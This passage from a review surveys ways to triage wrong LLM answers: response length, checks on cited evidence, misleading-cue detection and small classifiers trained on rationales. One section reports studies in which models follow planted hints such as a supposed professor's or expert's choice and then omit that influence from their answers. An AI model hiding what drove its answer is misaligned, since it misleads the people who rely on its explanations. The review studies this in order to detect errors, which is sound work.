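| Before this training | 0.558 | 0.618 |
| After GRPO | 0.585 | 0.559 |
| After Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 0.569 |

Length became slightly more informative in both cases, so the signal does not depend on the length bias. The gains were small, though, and about two-thirds of the gain under Dr. GRPO came from two of the ten datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. Skywork-OR1, another of the six models, was also trained without the length term, and its wrong answers were clearly longer. But its developers started from a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the length difference could have come from that starting model.

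#### Is reasoning training necessary?

Althoubi disputes the claim that length becomes useful only after reasoning training. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 across four reasoning setups and 0.878 across four non-reasoning ones. The highest individual value, 0.929, came from Gemma-3-27B, which according to Althoubi had no reasoning training. Two of the non-reasoning setups were Qwen3 models that had gone through reasoning training but had reasoning switched off, so only the two Gemma models test the claim.

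Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Length had AUROCs between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions, where responses vary less in length. Format cannot explain everything, because TriviaQA and NonambigQA are also open-ended, yet the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs of only 0.538 and 0.434 on them, while OpenThinker2 had 0.810 and 0.746. Both studies' results would make sense if length predicts mistakes only when responses can vary enough in length. Even an ordinary model writes out its working for a competition problem, but it can answer a trivia question in one line.

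A one-sentence rationale leaves little room as well, so none of these figures should be assumed to hold for rationales.

### Repeated attempts at the same question

When a model answers the same question many times, the difficulty stays fixed. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small reasoning models answer each question in two mathematics benchmarks ten times. They then ranked each set of ten answers from shortest to longest and computed the accuracy at each rank.

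In three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy rose with length and then fell, peaking at the second-shortest attempt in two cases and the fourth-shortest in one. In the remaining case, the shortest attempt was the most accurate. A rule that treats longer attempts as riskier would therefore lose little accuracy on these benchmarks by ignoring the initial rise, although it would underestimate the risk of a few short answers.

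*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* reports a similar pattern for a much larger model. DeepSeek-R1 made 50 attempts at each of 30 competition problems, and the researchers grouped each problem's attempts into five bins by length. On many problems, accuracy rose with length up to a point and then fell. The best length differed from problem to problem, so no single cut-off suits them all.

Difficulty cannot explain the fall in accuracy among attempts at the same problem. For comparing such attempts, length may be more informative than words of doubt, which did not separate right answers from wrong ones when Nyandwi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a model in reasoning mode. But a token limit probably explains part of Su and colleagues' result. They stopped every attempt at about 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers on the harder benchmark averaged more than 6,000. Many of the longest attempts may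 have been wrong only because the model was cut off before it finished.

### Questions that are too easy or too hard

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* also tested multiplication, where the researchers could control the difficulty. With numbers of up to six digits, the model was always right, however long it reasoned. With numbers of more than twelve digits, it was almost always wrong. Reasoning length mattered only for numbers in between, where accuracy again rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer.

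The same limit appears in the benchmarks that Vanhoyweghen and colleagues used. On Omni-MATH, where the models solved most of the problems, accuracy fell with every 1,000 extra words by 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 6.2% for DeepSeek-R1. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were rarely right, accuracy showed no pattern with length. Devic and colleagues found that length and stated confidence both became less informative on subsets of questions where accuracy was poor. Accuracy in their main experiments ranged from 37% to 90%, so those results provide little evidence about harder material.

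One reason may be that models' explanations do not keep getting longer as questions get harder. DeepScaleR, one of Su and colleagues' models, averaged 6,646 tokens on questions that it sometimes got right but the other model never did. It averaged 5,846 on questions that both models always got wrong. A model that lacks the knowledge to make progress may stop early, and the short explanation then makes its answer look more likely to be correct than it is.

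Length also gives little warning of mistakes that come from material in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* gave DeepSeek-R1 100 factual questions, each with a passage that was accurate, contained a false answer or was irrelevant.

| Passage supplied | Average response length | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 199 tokens | Gave the accurate answer 70% of the time |
| False | 219 tokens | Gave the false answer 78% of the time |
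| Irrelevant | 1,311 tokens | Declined to answer 94% of the time |

A length detector would flag the responses to irrelevant passages, where the model nearly always answered that it did not know. It would miss most of the false answers, because they were barely longer than the accurate ones.

### Overlapping lengths and the padding experiment

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured trace length in three more recent reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1) on four benchmarks. The median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the benchmark. They excluded responses that ran out of tokens, so those responses did not cause the gap.

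Despite the large ratios, the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped heavily. The average AUROC of length was 0.686, so in nearly a third of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer had the longer trace. If the lengths follow bell curves of equal width on a suitable scale, a cut-off that flags 15% of the right answers would catch about 36% of the wrong ones. In the batch of 1,000 answers with 200 wrong, reviewers would check 193 answers and find 73 mistakes, and the error rate among the accepted answers would fall from 20% to about 16%.

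Braun and colleagues also sorted the responses into ten groups of similar length and measured the AUROC within each group. The AUROC for length itself fell to 0.524, as expected, because the grouping removes most of the differences in length. The method is more useful for testing other detectors. If a detector's AUROC also falls close to 0.5 within the groups, the detector was mostly measuring length.

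The padding experiment shows how length can distort a score even when the answer stays the same. The researchers had Gemma 4 answer 24 easy questions, such as "What color is snow?", without any reasoning. They then filled the reasoning block with counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") in increasing amounts, up to 20,000 tokens, and kept the answers unchanged. At each length, they confirmed that the model would still have given the same answer, so the padding could not have made any answer less correct.

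A detector that uses length alone would rate the answer "white" as far more likely to be wrong after 20,000 tokens of counting than with no reasoning. Scores that add up a quantity over all tokens, such as the total improbability of the text, also rose with the padding. Scores that average over tokens drifted towards the value for the counting, because its highly predictable tokens diluted the rest. Counting adds no words of doubt, so it would leave a raw hedge count unchanged but push the hedge density towards zero.

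The experiment shows that extra length is not in itself evidence of a mistake, but it cannot show how often length misleads a detector in practice, because it used 24 easy questions and real traces do not consist of counting. Length is informative only when the model wrote more because the question was difficult for it. Other things can also lengthen a trace, such as a higher reasoning setting or an irrelevant document in the prompt, and a length detector would respond to all of them.

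### Using length in practice

#### Compare lengths within one model and task

In *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026) show why explanation lengths from different models should not be compared directly. They asked 13 models to explain how two apparently contradictory statements could both be true. For example, Cassie may hate coffee but buy it every day because it is her job to fetch it for her colleagues. Another model judged whether each explanation reconciled the statements, and agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

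The researchers found that doubling the length of the output was associated with 44.3% lower odds of success, after adjusting for the model and for how contradictory people found the statements. A model with a 50% chance of success at one length would have about a 36% chance at twice that length. But Qwen3.5 models used around 60 times as many tokens as GPT-5.6 models, so a shared cut-off of 1,000 tokens would flag most of Qwen's explanations and hardly any of GPT's.

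Pooling models can reverse the relationship between length and failure. The smallest Gemma 4 model averaged a little over 500 tokens and succeeded 23% of the time, while the 12-billion-parameter version averaged more than 2,000 tokens and succeeded 47% of the time. In a combined batch, long explanations would look more likely to be successful, although each model's unsuccessful explanations were longer on average than its successful ones.

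A trace's length is best compared with the lengths of other traces from the same model, on the same task and with the same reasoning setting. Because a few traces are usually far longer than the rest, it helps to take the logarithm of the token count first, then calculate how many standard deviations that logarithm is from the average. A team should recompute the averages when the model, task or reasoning setting changes, or when the developer releases a version trained to write less.

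#### Separate the outputs that hit the token limit

An output that reaches the token limit may contain no final answer, so a grader will mark it wrong. It is also among the longest in the batch. Including such outputs makes length look better than it is. Suppose 50 of the 200 wrong answers in the batch hit the limit, and length has an AUROC of only 0.60 for the other 150. The 50 are longer than every right answer, so the overall figure is

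(50 × 1.00 + 150 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.70.

*TrimR* (2025), which proposes a way to shorten traces, reports an extreme case. On two mathematics benchmarks, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B dropped from above 80% or 90% to zero as its outputs grew longer. The model often repeated itself until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

A team can find outputs cut off at the token limit without a detector, because the software that runs the model normally records why it stopped. The team can rerun these outputs with a higher limit or send them straight to review, then test whether length predicts mistakes using only the completed answers. Althoubi recommends reporting the token limit and the share of outputs that reach it separately for each dataset, because a combined figure can hide the datasets where the limit matters.

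Answers that a grading program cannot parse need the same treatment. In Althoubi's data, these answers were longer than average and were counted as wrong, which made length look like a better predictor of mistakes than it was in some of the multiple-choice results.

#### Check the direction

On NonambigQA, the AUROC for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B was 0.434, which is below 0.5, so its longer answers were right slightly more often. A team that assumed longer answers were more likely to be wrong would have sent the safer answers to review. Length also lost much of its predictive power when Althoubi applied it to new benchmarks, so a published result cannot replace a team's own check.

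The check needs a modest number of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. With 200 answers, 40 of them wrong, an estimated AUROC of 0.69 has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way. That is precise enough to show that longer answers are more likely to be wrong, but not whether length is a fairly good signal or a weak one. Sorting the answers into four or five groups by length and comparing their error rates is also useful. If the shortest group has a higher error rate than the next one, errors don't increase steadily with length, and the team should flag unusually short answers as well as long ones.

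## Checking which evidence the explanation cites

Word counts and length don't show what evidence an explanation uses. For example, when a supplied passage contained a false answer, DeepSeek-R1 usually repeated it in a response of ordinary length. Checking cue selection, meaning which features of the input an explanation cites as evidence, might catch such mistakes. Even an explanation that sounds certain may rely on the wrong passage, a superficial keyword or a suggestion planted in the prompt.

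*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives an invented example from content moderation. A model removes a comment about some "b****'n great barbecue" and explains that the comment contains a swear word, which it calls a personal attack. The comment does contain the word but attacks nobody. The mistake becomes obvious only when the model has to quote the whole comment.

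A program can check with little compute whether the cited text appears in the input, whether it overlaps with the passage that matters, and whether the explanation includes a cue known to mislead.

### Does the cited text exist?

For this check, the model is prompted to quote its evidence, and a program searches the input for each quotation. The program should ignore differences in capitals and spacing. It should also require a minimum length for each quotation, because a single word such as the swear word above will nearly always match.

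Elbakian and Carton had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro label 300 texts from each of five datasets and quote the evidence for each label. On three datasets, the models failed to produce any valid quotation less than 5% of the time. On Evidence Inference, which consists of long scientific articles, GPT-4 failed 40% of the time and Gemini 25%. The researchers left these failures out of their later analysis, so their results don't show whether a failed quotation predicts a wrong label.

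Better evidence comes from law. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) asked models whether a cited page supported a legal passage, and changed some citations to point to the wrong page. Some passages quoted the cited authority word for word. When GPT-5 accepted a bad citation in hard cases of this kind, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time, so a simple text search would have caught most of these mistakes. The wording of the explanations didn't reveal the mistakes. For about two-thirds of all the bad citations they accepted, models asserted that the page "expressly states" the point or used similar language.

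A real quotation may still not support the claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examined clinical claims whose quotations had passed an exact-match test. Under a strict standard, a judge model rated the quotations as supporting 79% of the claims from GPT-5 mini, 62% from GPT-5.4 mini and 36% from GPT-4.1 mini.

### Does it overlap with the passage that matters?

In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) tested whether answers are more often wrong when the explanation misreports the input. They called an explanation factual if the input supported it, and consistent if the answer followed from it. Their main model was InstructGPT, a predecessor of today's chat models.

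The researchers judged by hand whether the explanations were factual on 250 questions from Adversarial HotpotQA, which adds misleading paragraphs to the material a model must read. Their percentages imply that 51 explanations were not factual and that 48 of those came with wrong answers. Another 47 wrong answers had factual explanations. Flagging the nonfactual explanations therefore caught about half the wrong answers with three false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.74. Consistency was less useful, because 91% of the explanations were consistent with their answers and many of those answers were wrong.

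On an artificial dataset of simple facts about people, a program could judge whether an explanation was factual by looking for each of its sentences in the input. The AUROC was about 0.90 when the model answered before explaining, but only about 0.63 when it explained first. In the answer-first version, Ye and Durrett also used the check to choose between answers. If an explanation failed, the program moved on to the model's next most probable answer, up to the fifth. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

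#### Scoring overlap by counting words

Real explanations rarely copy whole sentences, so Ye and Durrett approximated factuality by counting shared words. For a sentence *E* and the paragraphs *P* of the input, the score is

*V*(*E*) = max over *P* of |*E* ∩ *P*| / |*E*|,

which is the largest share of the sentence's words that any one paragraph contains. The explanation as a whole gets the score of its worst sentence.

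One of their examples shows how this measure can score a wrong sentence above a correct paraphrase. The question is how many chapters an artist's best-known manga, "Seito Shokun!", has. The expected answer is 24, but InstructGPT wrote that "Seito Shokun!" has 64 chapters, taking the number from a paragraph about a different title. Three of the sentence's five words (leaving out an opening "Second") appear in the correct paragraph, so it scores 0.6. With the right number it would score 0.8, but the correct paraphrase "Seito Shokun! ran to 24 volumes" would score only 0.5.

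Ye and Durrett then combined overlap with the model's own probabilities. Their calibrator computes

*p̂* = softmax(*W*[*p*; *v*] + *b*),

where *p* holds the original probabilities, *v* is the overlap score, and the program learns *W* and *b* from labelled examples. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

On Adversarial HotpotQA, the accuracy of the accepted answers, averaged over all cut-offs, rose from 64.4% to 68.8% with 64 labelled examples. On e-SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 59.4% before calibration. With 128 labelled examples, it rose to 65.4% using probabilities alone and 68.5% using overlap as well. Adding overlap didn't help when there were only 32 labelled examples. Even a crude overlap score therefore carried some information that the probabilities lacked,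 at least for a model of that period.

#### Comparing the citation with human-marked evidence

Elbakian and Carton used a stricter standard. In all five of their datasets, people had marked the passages that were the basis for the correct label (the gold evidence). The researchers scored each answer's quotations by precision (how much of the quoted text people had also marked) and recall (how much of the marked text the model quoted). They combined these into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. The table gives the averages for GPT-4.

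| Dataset | Task | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | Checking scientific claims | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack | Finding personal attacks | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference | Comparing medical treatments | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HealthFC | Checking health claims | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The difference on HealthFC was not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed similarly large gaps on SciFact and WikiAttack. On the other three datasets, some of its published F1 scores are higher than its precision and recall allow, so they are hard to interpret.

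The large gaps in the first two rows are probably misleading. In WikiAttack, people marked evidence only in comments that contained an attack. If GPT-4 wrongly calls a harmless comment an attack, anything it quotes counts as bad evidence, however sensible the choice. Wrong answers had an average recall of 0.92 and an average precision of 0.18, which fits this explanation. In such cases the gold evidence reveals the correct label, so comparing a quotation with it partly amounts to looking up the answer.

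To see why the models made mistakes, the researchers reran the questions they got wrong with the gold evidence supplied. In 40 of GPT-4's 55 mistakes on HealthFC, the model had missed much of the gold evidence and answered correctly once it received it. The overlap check still separated right from wrong answers poorly on this dataset, because the right answers had also missed much of the gold evidence. The documents often contained other evidence that was good enough.

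Gold evidence also takes a lot of work to produce, because someone has to read each document and mark it. That person could usually supply the label as well, so no team will have gold evidence for the answers it wants to triage. A team could mark a small sample to find out whether overlap predicts mistakes on its task, then use a substitute for the rest. In the classroom study, for example, where the telling words differed from label to label, a team could check whether each reason refers to the utterance it labels, which a sound reason should at least do.

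#### Good evidence with wrong answers, and the reverse

A model can find the right passage and misjudge it. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) gave 15 open-weight models pairs of clinical notes that differed by one sentence, which contained a medical error in only one note. The models judged each note separately and cited their evidence. The researchers counted a citation as a match for the sentence that differed if it passed a substring test or covered at least 60% of the words.

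In most of their failures, the models flagged an error in both notes. On one English test set, they cited the decisive sentence in both notes in an average of 38% of these failed pairs. In those pairs, an overlap check would have passed the false alarm on the correct note, because the model had cited the right sentence. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) reports a similar problem in question answering. Of 2,758 answers that did not match the answer key, 1,510 came after the system had read every necessary paragraph, although some of these were correct but worded differently.

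Right answers can also have poor support. In *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression predictions, 34 of 42 correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence for the label. In 6 of them, the evidence supported the opposite conclusion.

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, had annotators check a model's rationales for its predictions about the grammar and sounds of languages. The annotators found that 20.9% of the rationales contradicted the supplied evidence, though they agreed only moderately on which ones. Only about 7% of the predictions were wrong, so even if every wrong prediction had a contradictory rationale, about two-thirds of the contradictory rationales would accompany correct predictions.

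### Does it name a known misleading cue?

Researchers often study misleading cues by planting hints in prompts. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. They looked at cases where the model switched to that answer, usually from a right one. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for the non-reasoning model built from the same base. When the hint was a user asking "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged it.

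Rationales written after the answer reveal even less. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told four small open models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three models where the effect was measured on the full question set, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

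*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compares reasoning traces with final answers in 10,506 cases where one of twelve open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. Young searched both the trace and the answer for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

| Where the hint words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
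| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A keyword search would have found 88% of these cases in the traces but only 33% in the answers. For gpt-oss-120b, it would have found 93% in the traces and none in the answers. A team that sees only final answers will miss most hint-driven mistakes, and all of them for some models.

Young's analysis covers only cases where the model followed the hint, so it gives no false-alarm rate, and the 88% doesn't show how well the search would work as a detector. A model may also mention a hint to reject it, and some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", are common in ordinary explanations.

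Searching the prompt is more reliable than searching the explanation, because the prompt contains the hint whether or not the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) gives the wording of several common hints, including a supposed earlier answer by the same model and an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. A team could start its list of search phrases with these.

But a hint may be right. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, found that when option X was wrong, the sentence "A subject expert chose option X" switched models to X in 41.1% of the cases they had previously answered correctly. The equivalent sentence about what most people chose did so in 12.5%. When the expert's supposed choice was correct, accuracy was about 85%, compared with 49% without a hint. How much a team should distrust answers to prompts that include an expert's opinion depends on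 how often those opinions are right in its own data.

### Coherent explanations of wrong answers

Nobody can list every irrelevant detail that might mislead a model. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level economics problems. Each problem was given with and without a red herring, a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. Another model graded the responses against worked solutions. The results below are for prompts that asked for an explanation.

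| Measure | Without red herring | With red herring |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The red herring led to many more wrong answers, but the models' reasoning supported their answers about as often as without it. Checking whether an answer follows from its explanation would therefore miss most of the mistakes. With the red herring, 50.9% of responses had wrong answers, but only 15.4% failed that check. Even if every response that failed was wrong, the check would catch only about 30% of the mistakes.

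Akimitsu concludes that mistakes have to be detected from outside the response, for example by an independent solver. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it did not measure hedges or length, or record whether the explanations relied on the irrelevant passage. Checking for that passage might have worked, but only for someone who already knew it was irrelevant.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, models had to match three short texts to writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and give a cue for each choice. The 17-year-old had written formally and with some doubt, which several models took as a sign of maturity. In trials without added context, DeepSeek V4 assigned that text to an adult 38 times out of 42. Checking that the cited evidence exists would not have caught the error, because the text really was formal.

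DeepSeek V4 later criticised its own stereotyping far more than the other models did, but that was a poor guide to its judgment. Its accuracy over all three texts was 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing, while its average stated confidence was 88%. GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, and mentioned stereotyping in only 2 of its 114 explanations. Three texts are too few to show how common such errors are.

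### The three checks on one question

One of Chua and Evans's questions asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The right answer is Mississippian, but one version of the prompt says that a Stanford professor favours Hohokam. The table applies the checks to three published explanations, of which only the two wrong ones answer the prompt that mentions the professor. Overlap is the share of the explanation's words that also appear in the question, leaving out the answer options and the final statement of the answer.

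| Explanation | Cited details exist in the prompt? | Overlap | Names the professor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: the Mississippians built large earthen mounds and grew maize, beans and squash | Not all (beans and earthen mounds are missing) | 32% | No |
| Wrong: the Hohokam were the temple-mound builders and grew maize and squash | Yes | 61% | No |
| Wrong: Mississippian seems the best fit, but the professor chose Hohokam | Yes | 14% | Yes |

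The first check passes both wrong explanations and fails only the right one, because the right one adds facts from the model's own knowledge. The overlap score also ranks the first two explanations in the wrong order, because the wrong one mostly repeats the question. The third explanation is easy to catch because it names the professor and contains words of doubt such as "perhaps".

None of the checks catches the second explanation, which attaches the question's details to the wrong culture and never mentions the professor. Searching the prompt for the professor's opinion would flag every answer to that prompt, including any correct ones. To tell the first two explanations apart, a program would need a reference text that identifies the temple-mound builders, and a way to compare the claim with that text that does more than count shared words.

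## Training a small classifier on explanations

Hedge lists, length cut-offs and citation checks all require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A team with enough answers already marked right or wrong can instead train a classifier to learn which words signal mistakes. Ahtisham and colleagues did this with their short classroom rationales.

### What the classifier could check

*The TalkMoves Dataset* (Suresh, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) presents 567 transcripts of mathematics lessons. Two annotators labeled each teacher sentence with one of six talk moves or none. They agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.91 for every move), so their labels are a reliable standard. About 67% of the teachers' sentences contained no move. The two most common moves, at about 13% each, were Pressing for Accuracy ("Can you give an example of an ordered pair?") and Keeping Everyone Together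 ("What did Eliza just say her equation was?").

Ahtisham and colleagues used 63 of these transcripts, which contain 10,522 teacher utterances. Their prompt defined the moves, gave no examples, and asked for a reason only when the model assigned a move. The classifier can therefore catch a move that the model wrongly assigned, but not an utterance that it wrongly left unlabelled.

In *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?*, Vanacore and Kizilcec (2025) tested the same four models on the same sample of transcripts. With a similar prompt, the models found only 8% to 25% of the Keeping Everyone Together moves. They gave some of the missed moves a different label. They gave the rest no label and no reason, so a classifier had nothing to read. A team that cares about missed moves should also ask the model for a reason when it finds no move.

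### Turning reasons into numbers

The classifiers take numbers as input, so Ahtisham and colleagues converted each reason with TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). It gives a word a high value in a text if the word is frequent there and rare in other texts. The settings they mention belong to scikit-learn, a Python library, and scikit-learn's *Feature extraction* gives its default formula as

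tf-idf(*t*, *d*) = tf(*t*, *d*) × [ln((1 + *n*) / (1 + df(*t*))) + 1],

where tf(*t*, *d*) is the number of times word *t* occurs in text *d*, *n* is the number of texts, and df(*t*) is the number of texts that contain *t*. The program then scales the values for each text so that their squares add up to 1.

Suppose 23,000 of 24,190 reasons contain "teacher", 2,000 contain "repeats" and 500 contain "verbatim". In a reason containing only those three words, their values are 1.05, 3.49 and 4.88, which become 0.17, 0.57 and 0.80 after scaling. "Teacher" has little weight because nearly every reason contains it.

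The method ignores word order. Adding two- and three-word phrases improved the F1 score by less than 0.2 points, so the researchers used only single words, 3,227 in total.

They also removed English "stop words", common words such as "the" that supposedly carry little information. This is risky for detecting mistakes because stop-word lists can include informative words, as the scikit-learn documentation warns. Scikit-learn's built-in English list contains "might", "could", "perhaps", "not" and "because". If the researchers used that list, they removed most hedges before training, and the results below come from other words. The paper is inconsistent about this, since it gives "not" together with "verbatim" as a combination that one classifier might learn. A new project should keep the stop words.

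### Five classifiers and one ambiguity

The researchers trained five standard classifiers on 24,190 reasons and tested them on the other 6,110.

| Classifier | How it decides | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100 decision trees vote | 0.807 | 0.854 | 0.830 | 81.1% |
| Gradient boosting | Each new tree corrects the earlier ones | 0.764 | 0.867 | 0.812 | 78.3% |
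| Naive Bayes | Treats each word as separate evidence | 0.783 | 0.832 | 0.807 | 78.5% |
| Logistic regression | Adds up a weight for each word | 0.806 | 0.797 | 0.802 | 78.7% |
| Linear support vector machine | Also adds up weights, but seeks the widest gap between the classes | 0.798 | 0.780 | 0.789 | 77.4% |

The random forest won, but logistic regression was only 2.4 points less accurate, and its weights are much easier to inspect.

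An F1 of 0.83 is only 0.13 higher than a program would get by assigning every test example to the "positive" class, the class that the scores describe. About 54% of the test labels are positive, so that program would have an F1 of 0.70.

As noted earlier, the positive class could be the right labels or the wrong ones. The published figures are enough to rebuild the full table of results for each reading. With *N* test labels, accuracy *A*, precision *P* and recall *R*, the number of positive labels is

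*N*(1 − *A*) / [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*] = 1,155 / 0.350 ≈ 3,300.

The other four classifiers' figures also give about 3,300, so the calculation is sound.

| | If "positive" means right | If "positive" means wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 2,820 | 2,140 |
| Right labels flagged | 480 | 670 |
| Wrong labels flagged | 2,140 | 2,820 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 670 | 480 |
| Share of wrong labels caught | 76% | 85% |
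| Error rate before triage | 46% | 54% |
| Error rate among accepted labels | 19% | 18% |

The first reading, in which "positive" means a correct label, is more likely. The researchers coded correct labels as 1, the value that software normally treats as positive. Their separate classifier for Pressing for Reasoning also had an F1 of only 0.48. If "positive" meant wrong, flagging every label would have scored about 0.91, because Vanacore and Kizilcec found that 83% to 85% of these labels were wrong.

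Some evidence also supports the second reading. Combining Vanacore and Kizilcec's results for each move with the frequencies from Suresh and colleagues suggests that only about 42% of the assigned moves were right. But the same calculation gives a total of about 13,000 assigned moves, far fewer than the 30,300 in the larger dataset. That dataset may include repeated attempts, since the paper mentions "different generation attempts", and the 42% may not apply to it.

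The choice between the two readings doesn't matter much, because on both the random forest's AUROC at this cut-off is 0.81 and nearly one in five accepted labels is still wrong. That error rate is less than half the original rate, but it is probably still too high for accepting labels without further checks.

### How much comes from the label itself

A reason usually makes its label obvious. For example, "The teacher explicitly asks the student to provide the reasoning" matches the label Pressing for Reasoning. A classifier could learn to recognise that label and flag it as a likely mistake without learning anything about the quality of the reason.

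The models' error rates differ enough between kinds of label that the kind alone helps predict which labels are wrong. In Vanacore and Kizilcec's data, 15% to 17% of Pressing for Reasoning labels were right, compared with 58% to 65% of Pressing for Accuracy labels. A rule that flags every label of the three least reliable kinds and accepts the rest would be correct on about 68% of that study's labels. Ranking the labels by the error rate of their kind would give an AUROC of about 0.71.

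If those rates carry over, the label alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the random forest's advantage over guessing. Ahtisham and colleagues do not report a label-only baseline. They compare classifiers that all read the same reasons, so their results cannot show how much the explanation adds to the label.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that a word-based classifier can score well by relying on a quirk of the data. In 311 records of AI agents at work, a TF-IDF classifier found every step that annotators had marked as the error. Without the agents' reasoning, it found only 21.2%. But a rule based on where the reasoning stopped found 99.7%, and the classifier relied on words that signaled progress or a loop. A team that gets a near-perfect score should check for such a shortcut.

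#### Could the same utterance appear in training and testing?

The dataset has about three labels per utterance. If the researchers had split the labels at random, about 95% of the test labels would have had at least one other label for the same utterance in the training set. A classifier could then recognise an utterance from details that appear in several of its reasons, such as a floating object, and repeat what it learned about that utterance.

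The first version of the paper, which Ahtisham and colleagues released in February 2026, describes only a random split that balances right and wrong labels. The later conference version adds that each transcript went entirely into training or entirely into testing. The identical results in both versions support this, as does the size of the test set, which has 6,110 labels where an ungrouped 20% split would have exactly 6,060.

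The split therefore looks sound, but the published margins of error look too narrow. The random forest's F1 has a margin of ±0.009, about right for 6,110 independent labels. These labels come from perhaps a dozen lessons, and labels from the same lesson aren't independent because they share a teacher and a topic, so the true margin is wider.

### Which words went with mistakes

The researchers also counted words in four categories using Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a standard dictionary program. According to the abstract, wrong reasons were five times as likely to contain hedges such as "might" and twice as likely to contain "insight" words such as "think" and "realize". The frequency of contrast words such as "but" and "however" did not differ significantly (1.63 per 100 words in right reasons and 1.74 in wrong ones).

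Reasons for correct classifications contained more causal words such as "because" (0.18 per 100 words, compared with 0.12 for incorrect ones). These words are far too rare to support the paper's claim that causation is the primary predictor of correctness. Among 20-word reasons, at most 3.6% of those for correct classifications and 2.4% of those for incorrect ones would contain a causal word. Flagging every reason without a causal word as a likely mistake would give an AUROC of about 0.506. The reasons classify classroom talk and contain no derivations, so the paper's explanation that valid mathematical derivations need causal links doesn't fit either.

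Length gave a clearer pattern, with wrong reasons longer than right ones for most labels, so the link between length and mistakes can appear even in one-sentence rationales. The exception was Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas, where right reasons were longer, with a median of about 22 words, because a good reason has to mention the teacher and two students. A single length rule for all labels would send the better reasons for that label to review. All the differences were statistically significant, but with this many labels, even a difference too small to be useful could be significant.

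#### One classifier per label

The same word can also indicate a right reason for one label and a wrong reason for another. "Explain why" was typical of right reasons for Pressing for Reasoning, while "explain" was typical of wrong ones for Keeping Everyone Together. The researchers therefore trained a separate random forest for each label, which also prevents differences between labels from improving the classifier's results.

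The table compares the classifier's F1 with the F1 from accepting every label of that kind. Correct labels are the positive class, and their share is estimated from Vanacore and Kizilcec's results.

| Label | Share right | F1, accept everything | F1, separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for Accuracy | 63% | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Restating | 51% | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Pressing for Reasoning | 16% | 0.28 | 0.48 |
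| Getting Students to Relate | 54% | 0.70 | 0.46 |

In the first three rows, the classifier beats the simple rule, so the reasons seem to carry information beyond the label. This is the study's best evidence that the method works.

The paper emphasises the last row, because the general classifier had scored only 0.15 on that label. The separate classifier tripled that to 0.46, which is still poor and may be lower than the score from accepting every such label. Separate classifiers can also lower the score, since each one has less data to learn from. On Pressing for Accuracy, the general classifier scored 0.93 and the separate one 0.86. A separate classifier is worth using only for labels where it does better on held-out data.

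#### Differences between models

The random forest's F1 was above 0.85 for labels from GPT-5 and o3, but only 0.75 for those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's explanations for wrong labels read more like its explanations for correct ones, and that detection may get harder as models write more fluently.

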